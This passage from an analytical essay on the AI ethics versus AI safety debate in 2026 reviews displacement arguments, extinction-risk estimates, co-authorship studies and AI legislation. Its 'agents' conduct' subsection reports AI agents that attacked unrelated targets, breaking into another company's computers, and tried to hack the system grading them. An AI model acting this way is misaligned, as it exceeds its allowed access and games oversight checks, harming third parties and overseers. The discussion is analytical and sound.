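Lennard (2026) makes the displacement claim in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*. She leaves open whether the executives believe their warnings and argues that, either way, talk of existential risk is "a highly convenient way" to avoid dealing with harm that everyone already knows about. She adds a version of the authority claim, that the people who profit from the AI boom will probably also profit from investment in AI safety. She also finds the timing of the warnings suspicious, because people across the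 political spectrum were turning against data centres and AI in classrooms.

The timing is weak evidence, since the executives were responding to a crisis that a departing employee had started. Musk's conduct is better evidence for Lennard's view. He endorsed a slowdown to prevent future harm while his company was asking a court to dismiss the NAACP's lawsuit over the turbines at Southaven. This shows that warning about the future can be easier than dealing with a present complaint, but not that the warning made anyone care less about the turbines.

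Lennard's own examples also fit badly with the displacement claim. Opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms grew across party lines even though executives had been warning about extinction since 2023. It might have grown faster without the warnings, so some displacement is still possible. Merchant (2026), in *The politics and possibilities of ‘AI could kill us all’*, expects the opposite effect. He is sure that AI will not exterminate humanity, but he thinks the idea that it could may help the movement against large technology companies.

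Other critics extended Lennard's two claims. Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, complains that the technology world was too busy with imaginary doomsdays to notice a real confrontation between nuclear powers. But a nuclear war would also be a global catastrophe, so Biddle is complaining that one possible catastrophe drew attention away from another. Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, argues that working in the industry makes people less reliable commentators on AI. If so, insiders who say that the danger is remote are also less reliable.

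### The case for not building it

Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn't Exist* treats the warnings as a reason to act against the companies. The magazine had published Torres's attack on existential-risk framing five years earlier, but this article argues that AI clearly risks many kinds of catastrophe, whether or not it causes extinction, and asks why private companies should have so much power over the human future.

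The title's argument against the companies is based on their own beliefs, so readers can accept it without agreeing with Hubinger about the probability. A drug company that thought its product had a 10 percent chance of killing everyone would be wrong to sell it, even if outside chemists thought the company was mistaken.

Amodei answers in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that stopping is "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he thinks careful companies can make it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts the hopeful part of this more than he argues for it. The point about rivals is stronger, but it only supports letting companies continue until governments can bind everyone,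 and it doesn't give a company the right to impose the risk on people who never agreed to it.

Much of the American left was having the same argument. On 16 September the socialist magazine Jacobin published Richard Seymour's case that extinction talk is a sales pitch, and a day later it published Phillips's reply that the dangers are real and that unions and governments should confront them together. *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* (Futrelle 2026) also called for aggressive regulation. These writers distrust the companies as much as Lennard does, so that distrust doesn't by itself lead to the displacement claim.

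### Warming as the real existential threat

Hattiangadi, Dubhashi and colleagues (2026), in *Good News and Bad News About AGI and Climate Change*, reject the premise that the danger from AI is serious. Their argument has four steps:

1. A high estimate of the risk depends on expecting companies to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) soon. AGI is, roughly, AI that can match people at most intellectual work.
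2. That expectation depends on AI taking over AI research. Alan Chan and colleagues, including Hinton and Bengio, predict that this will happen completely by 2028 and lead quickly to superhuman AI.
3. Progress could stall for lack of better hardware, data or model designs, or because it needs a breakthrough in cognitive science that nobody has made.
4. Nobody knows how to build AGI, and there is no evidence that AI systems will soon work it out for themselves.

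Therefore the expectation is "baseless", and any rational estimate of the chance of extinction is minuscule.

The third step is a good reason to doubt a firm date such as 2028. But it supports only uncertainty, while the conclusion requires near-certainty that an obstacle will arise. Price saw the same mistake in the *Challenger* case, where managers treated the engineers' lack of proof that the seals would fail as a reason to launch.

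#### Automated research

Evidence from 2026 also weakens the fourth step. Amodei writes that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI is getting better at building its successors. He says this has begun across the industry, including at Anthropic. Chan and his co-authors also observe that AI research and development is already highly automated. Amodei has a commercial interest in making Anthropic's models sound powerful, but he cited the acceleration as a reason to slow down.

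Hattiangadi and colleagues answer that the ability to write and debug code is hardly enough. If people don't know how to build a machine more intelligent than themselves, they ask, why should the machines they build be able to? But programmers have long written chess software that plays better than they do, so a machine's abilities needn't stop at those of its makers. The six researchers are right that automating part of the work doesn't show that AI will do all of it by 2028. But the prediction extends a change already under way, so "baseless" is the wrong word for it.

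#### The agents' conduct

Hattiangadi and her co-authors object to saying that OpenAI's agents "went rogue". They argue that the agents have no intentions and were "reward hacking", which means completing a task in a way the designers did not want. They hold OpenAI fully responsible for the attack because it had trained the agents to be persistent, removed many safeguards and left them running for weeks without enough supervision.

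They are right about responsibility, and the "Stochastic Parrots" authors made a similar point in 2023. But the danger depends on how much a system can do when its training goes wrong and whether anyone can stop it, not on whether software has intentions. A robot vacuum cleaner can also find an unwanted way to score well, as they point out, but it can't break into another company's computers.

Amodei writes that incidents similar to OpenAI's, but less severe, have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. In the Hugging Face attack, he says, the agents attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the success of the group and tried to hack the system grading them. Persistence could explain why they tried to hack the grader, but it explains the attacks on unrelated targets less well.

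None of this shows that extinction is likely. Nobody was hurt in the Hugging Face attack, and Amodei accepts that it did minimal economic damage. That is reassuring for now, but it won't be if capabilities grow faster than safeguards.

#### The climate half of the argument

The six researchers expect AI to use 3 percent of the world's energy by 2030 and fossil fuels to supply most of the increase. They fear this could hasten catastrophic and irreversible climate change, which they call an existential risk. They cite a UN report that warming could reach 2.8°C by 2100.

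Here they hold their own claim to a lower standard than Chan's. They reject the danger from AGI because nobody can say precisely how it would come about, but how 2.8°C of warming would lead to human extinction is at least as unclear, and Ord couldn't find a way for it to happen even at much higher temperatures. Data centres are also still a minor cause of warming. Warming can be far more certain than AI to cause suffering without being more likely to cause extinction. Climate justice writers don't need to show that it is more likely to, because McLaughlin's argument for emission cuts and flood defences holds even if there is no risk of extinction.

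### When the people at risk are alive

In climate policy, existential-risk framing usually means weighing people suffering now against people who may live centuries from now. Any extinction from warming would probably take generations, so most of the expected harm falls on people not yet born. Coxon and Hubinger were talking about the next few years, so if they are right, the Kenyan data labeller and the father in Harris's speech are among those who could die.

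The earlier comparison between flood defences (measure A) and a cut in extinction risk (measure B) therefore gives a different result. If B now cuts the risk to the 8 billion people alive by one in 10,000, it saves an expected 800,000 lives (8 × 10⁹ × 10⁻⁴), without counting future people. That is eight times A's 100,000. If A's beneficiaries are counted three times because they are poor, B is still ahead by about 2.7 to 1.

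That extra weight ought to apply to B as well. More than eight in ten people live in low- and middle-income countries, so at least 640,000 of the 800,000 lives would be there. If each of these also counts three times, B is worth about 2.1 million lives, compared with 300,000 for A. This is generous to B, because many people in middle-income countries are better off than the families who need flood defences.

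Everything now depends on the size of the risk and on how much of it a measure can remove:

| Chance of extinction in the near future | Expected deaths among people now alive | Share of the risk B must remove to match A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 800 million | 0.0125% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8 million | 1.25% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 800,000 | 12.5% |
| 1 in a million | 8,000 | impossible |

On Hubinger's estimate, B would need to remove only one part in 8,000 of the danger. If Hattiangadi and colleagues are right that the risk is minuscule, A is the better choice even against a measure that removes all of it, and neither result involves longtermism.

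This calculation is based on living people, but it leaves out those a slowdown could harm by delaying medical treatments. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and says his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If slowing down delayed treatments that would have saved more than 800,000 people, B would do more harm than good.

The priority claim is weaker as a result. Critics can no longer object that the ranking sacrifices actual people for possible ones. Jecker and colleagues' point that people who never exist have not been wronged doesn't apply either. Critics have to argue instead that the probability is low, that nobody knows how to reduce it, or that duties to particular people limit how far anyone may add up lives. Crary's objection to comparing totals is unaffected, though it is harder to defend when most of the people on both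 sides of the comparison are alive and poor.

Much of the claim about distribution still holds. Biased decisions and exhaust fumes harm some people more than others, even though extinction would affect everyone equally. The gains from AI are also unequal, so people in Malawi would still share a risk taken mainly for other people's profit. A police force that jails an innocent man owes him compensation however likely extinction is, just as high emitters owe something to flood victims even if the money could save more lives elsewhere.

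A nearer danger may also strengthen the displacement claim. In Weber's theory of a finite pool of worry, worry about immediate threats displaces worry about distant ones. Hoes and Gilardi ran their experiments in 2024, when extinction seemed distant to most people. Readers might respond differently to an Anthropic researcher who puts the chance of extinction within a decade at one in ten.

### Why oil companies denied their danger and AI companies announce theirs

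Fossil fuel companies mostly played down what they knew about global warming. Geoffrey Supran and colleagues showed in 2023 that Exxon's scientists had forecast it accurately since the late 1970s, while the company publicly stressed how uncertain the science was. Warming was a by-product that made the fuel no more valuable to customers. With AI, the dangerous property is close to the one customers want, because software that could outwit humanity could presumably also do commercial work such as accounting.

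Serazio (2026) argues in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch* that a warning can also be an advertisement. Seymour's Jacobin article, *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), points out that years of such warnings have not hurt business. In *The AI distraction machine*, written weeks before Coxon resigned, Mulgan (2026) describes a contradiction in which executives must say that AI will transform the world in order to raise capital, but if it will, private companies are hardly the right ones to guide it. Mulgan thinks executives escape this contradiction by offering interesting but weak safety initiatives, nearly always as an alternative to legislation.

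Several facts support the view that the September warnings were self-serving. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Berkowitz suggests that putting safety first may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown designed by others, since Senator Bernie Sanders was already pushing to outlaw the most advanced AI. Anthropic filed to go public about six weeks after Amodei's essay. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared the companies to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that otherwise the warnings would look like a bid for "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies already in the market. Anthropic and OpenAI both released more capable models in November. Amodei had never promised to stop releasing models, though this also makes it hard to say what would count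 as breaking his word.

Other facts are more consistent with candour that went against the speakers' or their companies' interests. Coxon left the industry. Hubinger said publicly that his employer had no plan for its most important problem, which is unlikely to attract customers. Altman said OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do, though a company can have ordinary commercial reasons for such a delay. Shares in AI companies fell in the days after the warnings, as Lennard acknowledges. Anthropic has begun to work with embedded evaluators, and Amodei called in his November essay for legislation, including a speed limit on AI that improves itself, which is not what one would expect from Mulgan's account.

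The hype reading explains the executives' warnings better than the employees'. It doesn't require anyone to be lying, because a person can sincerely fear a technology and still prefer the remedies that suit their company. A company's support for a binding rule that cost it more than its rivals would be more useful evidence. Embedded evaluators are cheap for a company with billions of dollars in quarterly revenue, and no company has yet had to obey a speed limit.

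The companies may regret the warnings, because if an AI system causes a disaster, its maker will find it very hard to say that nobody saw it coming. Exxon, by contrast, could claim for decades that the science was unsettled, and it took researchers years to show what its own scientists had known.

### What the public thinks

Americans were worried about AI in the autumn of 2026. Berkowitz reports that data centres were unpopular, people were panicking about doom scenarios, and legislators had realised, 51 days before the midterm elections, that they could gain politically by cracking down on AI. Some were begging House Speaker Mike Johnson to keep the House in session so that it could act. Merchant writes that people who don't usually talk much about AI were asking him whether it would kill everyone.

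These are journalists' impressions, and they don't show how many people were worried or which danger they would tackle first. Someone may want a crackdown because of a nearby data centre, and a person can fear for human survival without ranking that above face recognition. The comparison with climate change has the same limitation. The Star's *The big threat has been climate change. Now comes AI* (2026) describes AI as having raced to the front of the global conversation, but people can talk more about AI without worrying less about the climate.

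The alarm also varied by country. Berkowitz writes that nobody in China was having a similar change of heart, and many poorer countries still want more AI. A slowdown agreed in Washington, where their people have no vote, would delay whatever benefits those people hope for.

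## Research proposals, laws and alliances that join the two AI camps

Since 2021, scholars have suggested several ways for AI ethics and AI safety researchers to work together without agreeing on which danger is worse. Legislators have written laws against one or both dangers, and in 2025 campaigners from both camps helped defeat a proposed federal ban on US states enforcing such laws.

### How far apart the two camps work

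Roytburg and Miller started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They searched for 216 keywords and had a language model discard irrelevant papers, which left 6,442. About 45 percent of these matched only safety keywords, 46 percent only ethics keywords and fewer than 10 percent both.

They then mapped co-authorship among the 4,564 authors who had at least two papers. In 83.1 percent of collaborations, both authors came from the same camp. The figures for each camp are lower, 73.5 percent for safety researchers and 68.2 percent for ethics researchers, because a collaboration across the divide counts once in the overall total but lowers both camps' figures. These percentages are consistent only if the count leaves out mixed authors or assigns each of them to a camp. Mixed authors make up half the network and are the most likely to work with both sides, so either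 choice could make the divide look wider than it is.

Roytburg and Miller also argue that contact between the camps depends on a few brokers. The best-connected 1 percent of authors lie on 58 percent of the shortest co-authorship chains between a safety researcher and an ethics researcher. But the figure was still 52.9 percent when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, so most of the concentration arises because a few people write with many others, whatever their field. The distances between researchers are better evidence of a divide, and they show a real but fairly modest gap. Only 16.9 percent of safety and ethics researchers are within five steps of each other, compared with 21.5 percent under random labels.

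Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh examined what papers in the two fields discuss. Their ethics sample includes everything from the two main AI ethics conferences since 2018, and their safety sample combines peer-reviewed papers with work from 35 laboratories and individual researchers. Besides the 32 papers that set out to discredit the other field, they found 72 that mention its concerns alongside their own without engaging with them, and 59 that try to solve a shared problem while acknowledging disagreements. These counts are approximate. The two researchers and their language model at first agreed only moderately, scoring 0.48 and 0.38 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The scores rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after the researchers read the model's reasons and changed their own answers where they found those reasons persuasive, which was bound to raise agreement.

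Although the two fields use different terms, both study why a model's decisions are hard to explain, how to teach it human values and whether benchmarks measure what they are supposed to. Values are the most common topic they share. About 30 percent of the 59 papers that bridge the fields deal with moral reasoning in AI, compared with 10 percent of those that don't. None of the 59 deals with making models robust against attack, compared with a fifth of the other papers.

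One camp's safeguard can cause the harm that concerns the other. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite a finding that methods for reducing toxic language can bias a model against marginalised groups. A safety team that measured only toxicity would count such a method as a success. They recommend studying these interactions systematically, including who bears the harm. Their results show that the camps have problems in common. The results don't show that the camps have common interests, because the research leaves out funding and conflicts in which one field can gain only at the other's expense. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh admit that money and lobbying may be the main causes of the hostility.

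### Three proposals for cooperation

In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) borrow Cass Sunstein's idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement" from constitutional law. People reach such an agreement when they support the same measure for different reasons and decide not to argue about them. Countries adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights this way, without settling where rights come from. Stix and Maas think the method suits urgent problems where the underlying dispute won't end soon.

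They suggest using it for military AI, disinformation, the publication of risky research and technology that secretly shapes what people believe. An AI ethics researcher and a longtermist could both vote for the same transparency rule on that last technology, the first because companies exploit people with it now and the second because a government might use it to fix its own values in place for ever.

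Stix and Maas argue that unity helps, contrasting a public quarrel in 2003 that reduced nanotechnology to a caricature with the campaign by scientists against anti-missile systems, which helped bring about a 1972 arms treaty. A few chosen cases can't establish that unity made the difference, and the scientists also had the advantage of a single, specific goal.

Stix and Maas see several weaknesses in their own proposal. Allies who have never discussed their reasons won't know in advance where their agreement ends, and a quick deal may cut short a discussion that would have led both sides to a better policy. They may also settle for a vague principle, such as "responsible AI", that changes nothing. Careful drafting can prevent vagueness, but the money must still be divided. Suppose both camps campaign for an AI inspectorate and get one with 50 staff. The director must decide how many of them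 examine hiring software and how many test frontier models. That reopens the question the allies set aside, and the richer camp will probably have better access to the inspectorate. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe a similar danger, in which researchers in one field cite the other's concerns as "rhetorical cover" without changing their own priorities.

Sætra and Danaher (2023), in *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*, prefer to discuss the priorities openly, using corporate risk-management methods. A risk matrix sorts dangers by likelihood and impact. They tentatively give runaway AI a low likelihood and a very high impact, and biased decisions a very high likelihood and a lower impact. A government can then tolerate each danger, reduce it, transfer it to someone else or stop the activity that causes it. It could acknowledge the risk of extinction and decide to tolerate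 it for now.

The matrix makes it harder for either camp to ignore the other's subject, but the ranking depends on the scale. Suppose an official scores likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 and multiplies them. Extinction might score 1 × 5 = 5 and bias 5 × 2 = 10, so bias comes first. If the official instead multiplies the probability by the number of deaths, extinction comes first at any probability close to Ord's or Hubinger's. The choice of scale therefore largely decides the dispute over priority. The matrix also doesn't record who suffers, so it can't represent the distribution claim.

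Sætra and Danaher compare society to a chemical company that cleans up its spills while planning for a future in which its carbon-intensive business is no longer viable. But a company has one board that answers for both problems, whereas the officials who decide how much AI risk to tolerate are rarely the people who go to jail because of a faulty face recognition match. Sætra and Danaher accept that some critics consider any ranking of risks political. They doubt that someone like Bender would want to fill in a risk matrix with people worried about extinction, whom she called "not natural allies" of those concerned with present harm.

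Bristow and colleagues think that dividing the debate into two camps is part of the problem. The division leaves out open-source developers, security specialists, people who want AI to progress faster and much of the world outside the West. Once people pick a side, they caricature opponents more easily and find it harder to admit doubts about their own position. Bristow and colleagues value "surprising validators", such as a safety researcher who publicly criticises colleagues for dismissing concerns about biased algorithms. They also suggest testing disputed claims, as Hoes and Gilardi did with the claim that talk of existential risk distracts from AI's immediate harms. Finally, they suggest making separate teams within an institution responsible for different dangers, much as the Paris Agreement sets separate goals for mitigation and adaptation.

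Bristow and colleagues identify disagreement over whether AI could escape human control at all as a basic source of the quarrel. Courtesy won't settle this, because a person who thinks escape is practically impossible will regard money spent on preventing it as wasted. Some AI ethics researchers would cooperate if safety researchers acknowledged that talk of extinction benefits technology companies. The acknowledgement would require little of safety researchers and might build trust, but it would not increase funding for AI ethics.

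### Laws against one danger or both

Legislators have tried both combined and separate laws:

| Law | Main duties | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (2024) | Check high-risk systems for bias; test the most powerful models and reduce their risks | Duties for powerful models apply; most high-risk duties postponed to December 2027 |
| California's SB 53 (2025) | Publish a plan for catastrophic risk; report critical incidents within 15 days; protect whistleblowers | In force since January 2026 |
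| New York's RAISE Act (2025) | Publish a similar plan; report incidents within 72 hours | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| Colorado's original AI law (2024) | Take reasonable care to prevent discrimination; assess high-risk systems every year | Replaced in May 2026, before it took effect |
| Colorado's replacement (2026) | Tell people about automated decisions; explain unfavourable ones; offer human review | Takes effect in January 2027 |

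The EU law is the most ambitious. It bans some uses, such as building face recognition databases by collecting photographs indiscriminately from the internet. Companies that sell software for hiring, lending or policing must examine their data for bias and make human oversight possible. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must look for "systemic" risks, reduce them and report serious incidents. The law presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

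California's SB 53 and the RAISE Act apply mainly to a few companies that train the largest models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. SB 53 counts a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of damage. Software that unfairly rejected a million job applicants would not meet that definition. SB 53 is also fairly mild towards the companies it covers, since it mostly requires them to publish and follow safety plans they write themselves.

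Colorado's original law protected people from discrimination in decisions about jobs, loans, housing, health care and other essentials. The legislature postponed it, then replaced it. The new law gives rejected applicants an explanation and a chance to have a person review the decision, but it drops the general duty to prevent discrimination, so companies no longer have to check in advance whether their software treats groups differently.

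Within two years, two large states passed laws on catastrophic risk while Colorado weakened its law on discrimination. The number of businesses affected explains this better than the idea that fear of extinction displaced concern about discrimination. A law on frontier models affects a handful of developers, while Colorado's applied to employers, banks, insurers and hospitals, all of which have lobbyists. The people who attacked the Colorado law weren't worried about extinction. Businesses complained about the cost, and President Trump objected in a December 2025 order that the law might force AI models to give false answers.

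California has adopted and rejected measures on both catastrophic risk and present harms, which also counts against the view that attention to one simply displaces attention to the other. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, which addresses catastrophic risk, on 29 September 2025, and state rules against discrimination by automated hiring systems took effect two days later. In October he vetoed a bill to limit employers' use of software to discipline and dismiss workers because he considered it too broad. He had vetoed a stricter bill on catastrophic risk the year before.

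The EU's code of practice for powerful AI models is better evidence that one concern can crowd out another. Early drafts included large-scale discrimination among the main systemic risks. The final version, published in July 2025, requires every signatory to assess four risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Discrimination is no longer on the list, though developers must still consider threats to fundamental rights when they look for further risks.

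Supporters of the code could reply that the rules for high-risk systems already cover discrimination. In 2026, however, the EU agreed to postpone most of those rules by 16 months while keeping the duties for powerful models in place, so addressing both dangers in one law did not guarantee that both sets of duties would take effect together. Missing technical standards and complaints about cost explain the delay better than fear of extinction does, and the same package of amendments banned AI tools that make fake nude images of real people. Still, an applicant whom biased software rejects in early 2027 will have less protection than the EU promised in 2024.

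### The fight over a federal ban on state laws

In May 2025 Republicans in the House of Representatives added a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws to their budget bill. It would have blocked Colorado's law against discrimination by AI systems and any state law on catastrophic risk, so it threatened the interests of both camps.

Demand Progress, a progressive campaign group, organised a letter against the ban. More than 140 organisations signed it, including the Southern Poverty Law Center, the Economic Policy Institute and a union of Google workers. The organisations warned of both discrimination and "unpredictable safety risks", as quoted by EPIC (2025), a privacy group that also signed. Common Sense Media, which campaigns on children and technology, reported a petition in *More than 60,000 Americans Urge the U.S. Senate*. Dario Amodei argued publicly that a ten-year ban was too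 blunt.

The Senate Commerce Committee's *10 Organizations, 10 Different Reasons to Oppose the 10-Year AI Moratorium* collects statements from groups opposed to the moratorium. The Teamsters union objected to special treatment for a select few at workers' expense. Encode AI, a youth organisation that had co-sponsored the catastrophic-risk bill Newsom vetoed, talked about deepfake pornography and scams against elderly people. It presumably chose these present harms because senators would find them more persuasive than catastrophic risks. Here, at least, people worried about catastrophe were drawing attention to the harms that AI ethics researchers study.

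The House passed the budget bill, including the ban, by 215 votes to 214. In the Senate, Ted Cruz tried to save the ban by tying it to federal broadband money, and then negotiated a five-year version with fellow Republican Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee. Blackburn abandoned the deal because she thought it would leave children and musicians unprotected. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

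The senators agreed less than that margin suggests, since Cruz himself voted to remove the ban once the deal had failed. The margin is also weak evidence of the two AI camps' influence. Republican governors and state attorneys general opposed the ban too, largely to defend their states' powers, and Republican senators had more reason to listen to them than to Demand Progress.

Even so, this was an incompletely theorized agreement of the kind Stix and Maas had recommended, and both camps gained from it. California was able to pass SB 53 less than three months later. The agreement was also unusually easy to keep, because the allies had to agree only that states should remain free to legislate. They never had to choose which laws the states should pass or divide any money.

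Efforts to override state laws soon returned. In December 2025 Public Citizen (2025), a consumer group, told a congressional committee that these efforts were continuing, along with attempts to give AI developers broad immunity. In June 2026 Demand Progress gathered more than 130 groups, including a large service workers' union and the Center for Biological Diversity, to oppose the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. The groups said the bill, introduced by one Republican and one Democrat, would end state enforcement. The alliance would face a harder test if Congress proposed a more selective bill that offered strict federal rules on catastrophic risk in exchange for overriding state laws on discrimination. AI safety groups could then get much of what they want by abandoning their allies.

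### The Sanders and Casar bill

Senator Bernie Sanders has tried to combine the two camps' concerns in legislation. In March 2026 he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a halt to building data centres. His office described it in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* as a pause "to ensure the safety of humanity". The halt would last until Congress passed a law to protect workers, privacy, civil rights and the future of humanity, among other things. According to *Sanders and AOC Seek Moratorium on AI Data Center Construction*, Ocasio-Cortez spoke of surveillance by immigration authorities, sexual deepfakes and rising electricity bills, then called for a way to deal with AI's "existential harm" to society. Like Harris in 2023, she used "existential" for damage well short of extinction.

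Sanders also makes a version of the authority claim. In *AI Is a Threat to Everything the American People Hold Dear*, he cites a poll in which only 5 percent of Americans thought that people and organisations representing their interests were leading AI development.

Bernie Sanders's September bill with Representative Greg Casar has a narrower purpose, which is to ban superintelligence. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) calls him the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban. The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face what the sponsors call a "corporate death penalty". The United States would have to seek international agreements to keep other countries from building superintelligence too.

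*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, defines superintelligence to include any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. Companies could argue for years about whether models already on sale fit that definition. If a court read it broadly, the new department might have to supervise the destruction of products that millions of people use, but a narrow reading might exempt dangerous systems.

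Support for the bill reaches beyond AI safety. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, names a safety researcher at OpenAI and an engineer at Google DeepMind among its backers. The engineer thought an existential catastrophe was the most likely outcome of the present course. The environmental group Food & Water Watch, in *Congress: It's Time to Ban Artificial Superintelligence!*, asks its supporters to send Congress a model letter that cites Hubinger's estimate of the risk of extinction and accuses AI companies of ruining communities with dirty data centres. The group, which usually campaigns for clean water and a livable climate, treats the extinction warning as a reason to act against a present polluter. Its supporters may care much more about the data centres than about superintelligence. In a poll that Cappelletti cites, 53 percent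 of Americans were very or extremely concerned about AI's environmental impact, up from 41 percent a year earlier.

Neither Cappelletti nor the sponsors' announcement lists an AI ethics organisation among the supporters. Such organisations have an obvious reason to hesitate, since the bill, like the pause proposed in 2023, would not affect police use of face recognition. Sanders' office, in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, justifies the bill by citing agents that escape control and the danger of new biological weapons, and does not mention discrimination or face recognition. The department's listed tasks are to monitor frontier systems, supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and ensure the destruction of any superintelligence.

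People living near data centres have more to gain from a pause, but they may wait a long time for one. Cappelletti gives the bill little chance in a Republican Congress that has struggled to agree on far milder rules, and the sponsors will have to reintroduce it when a new Congress meets in January 2027.
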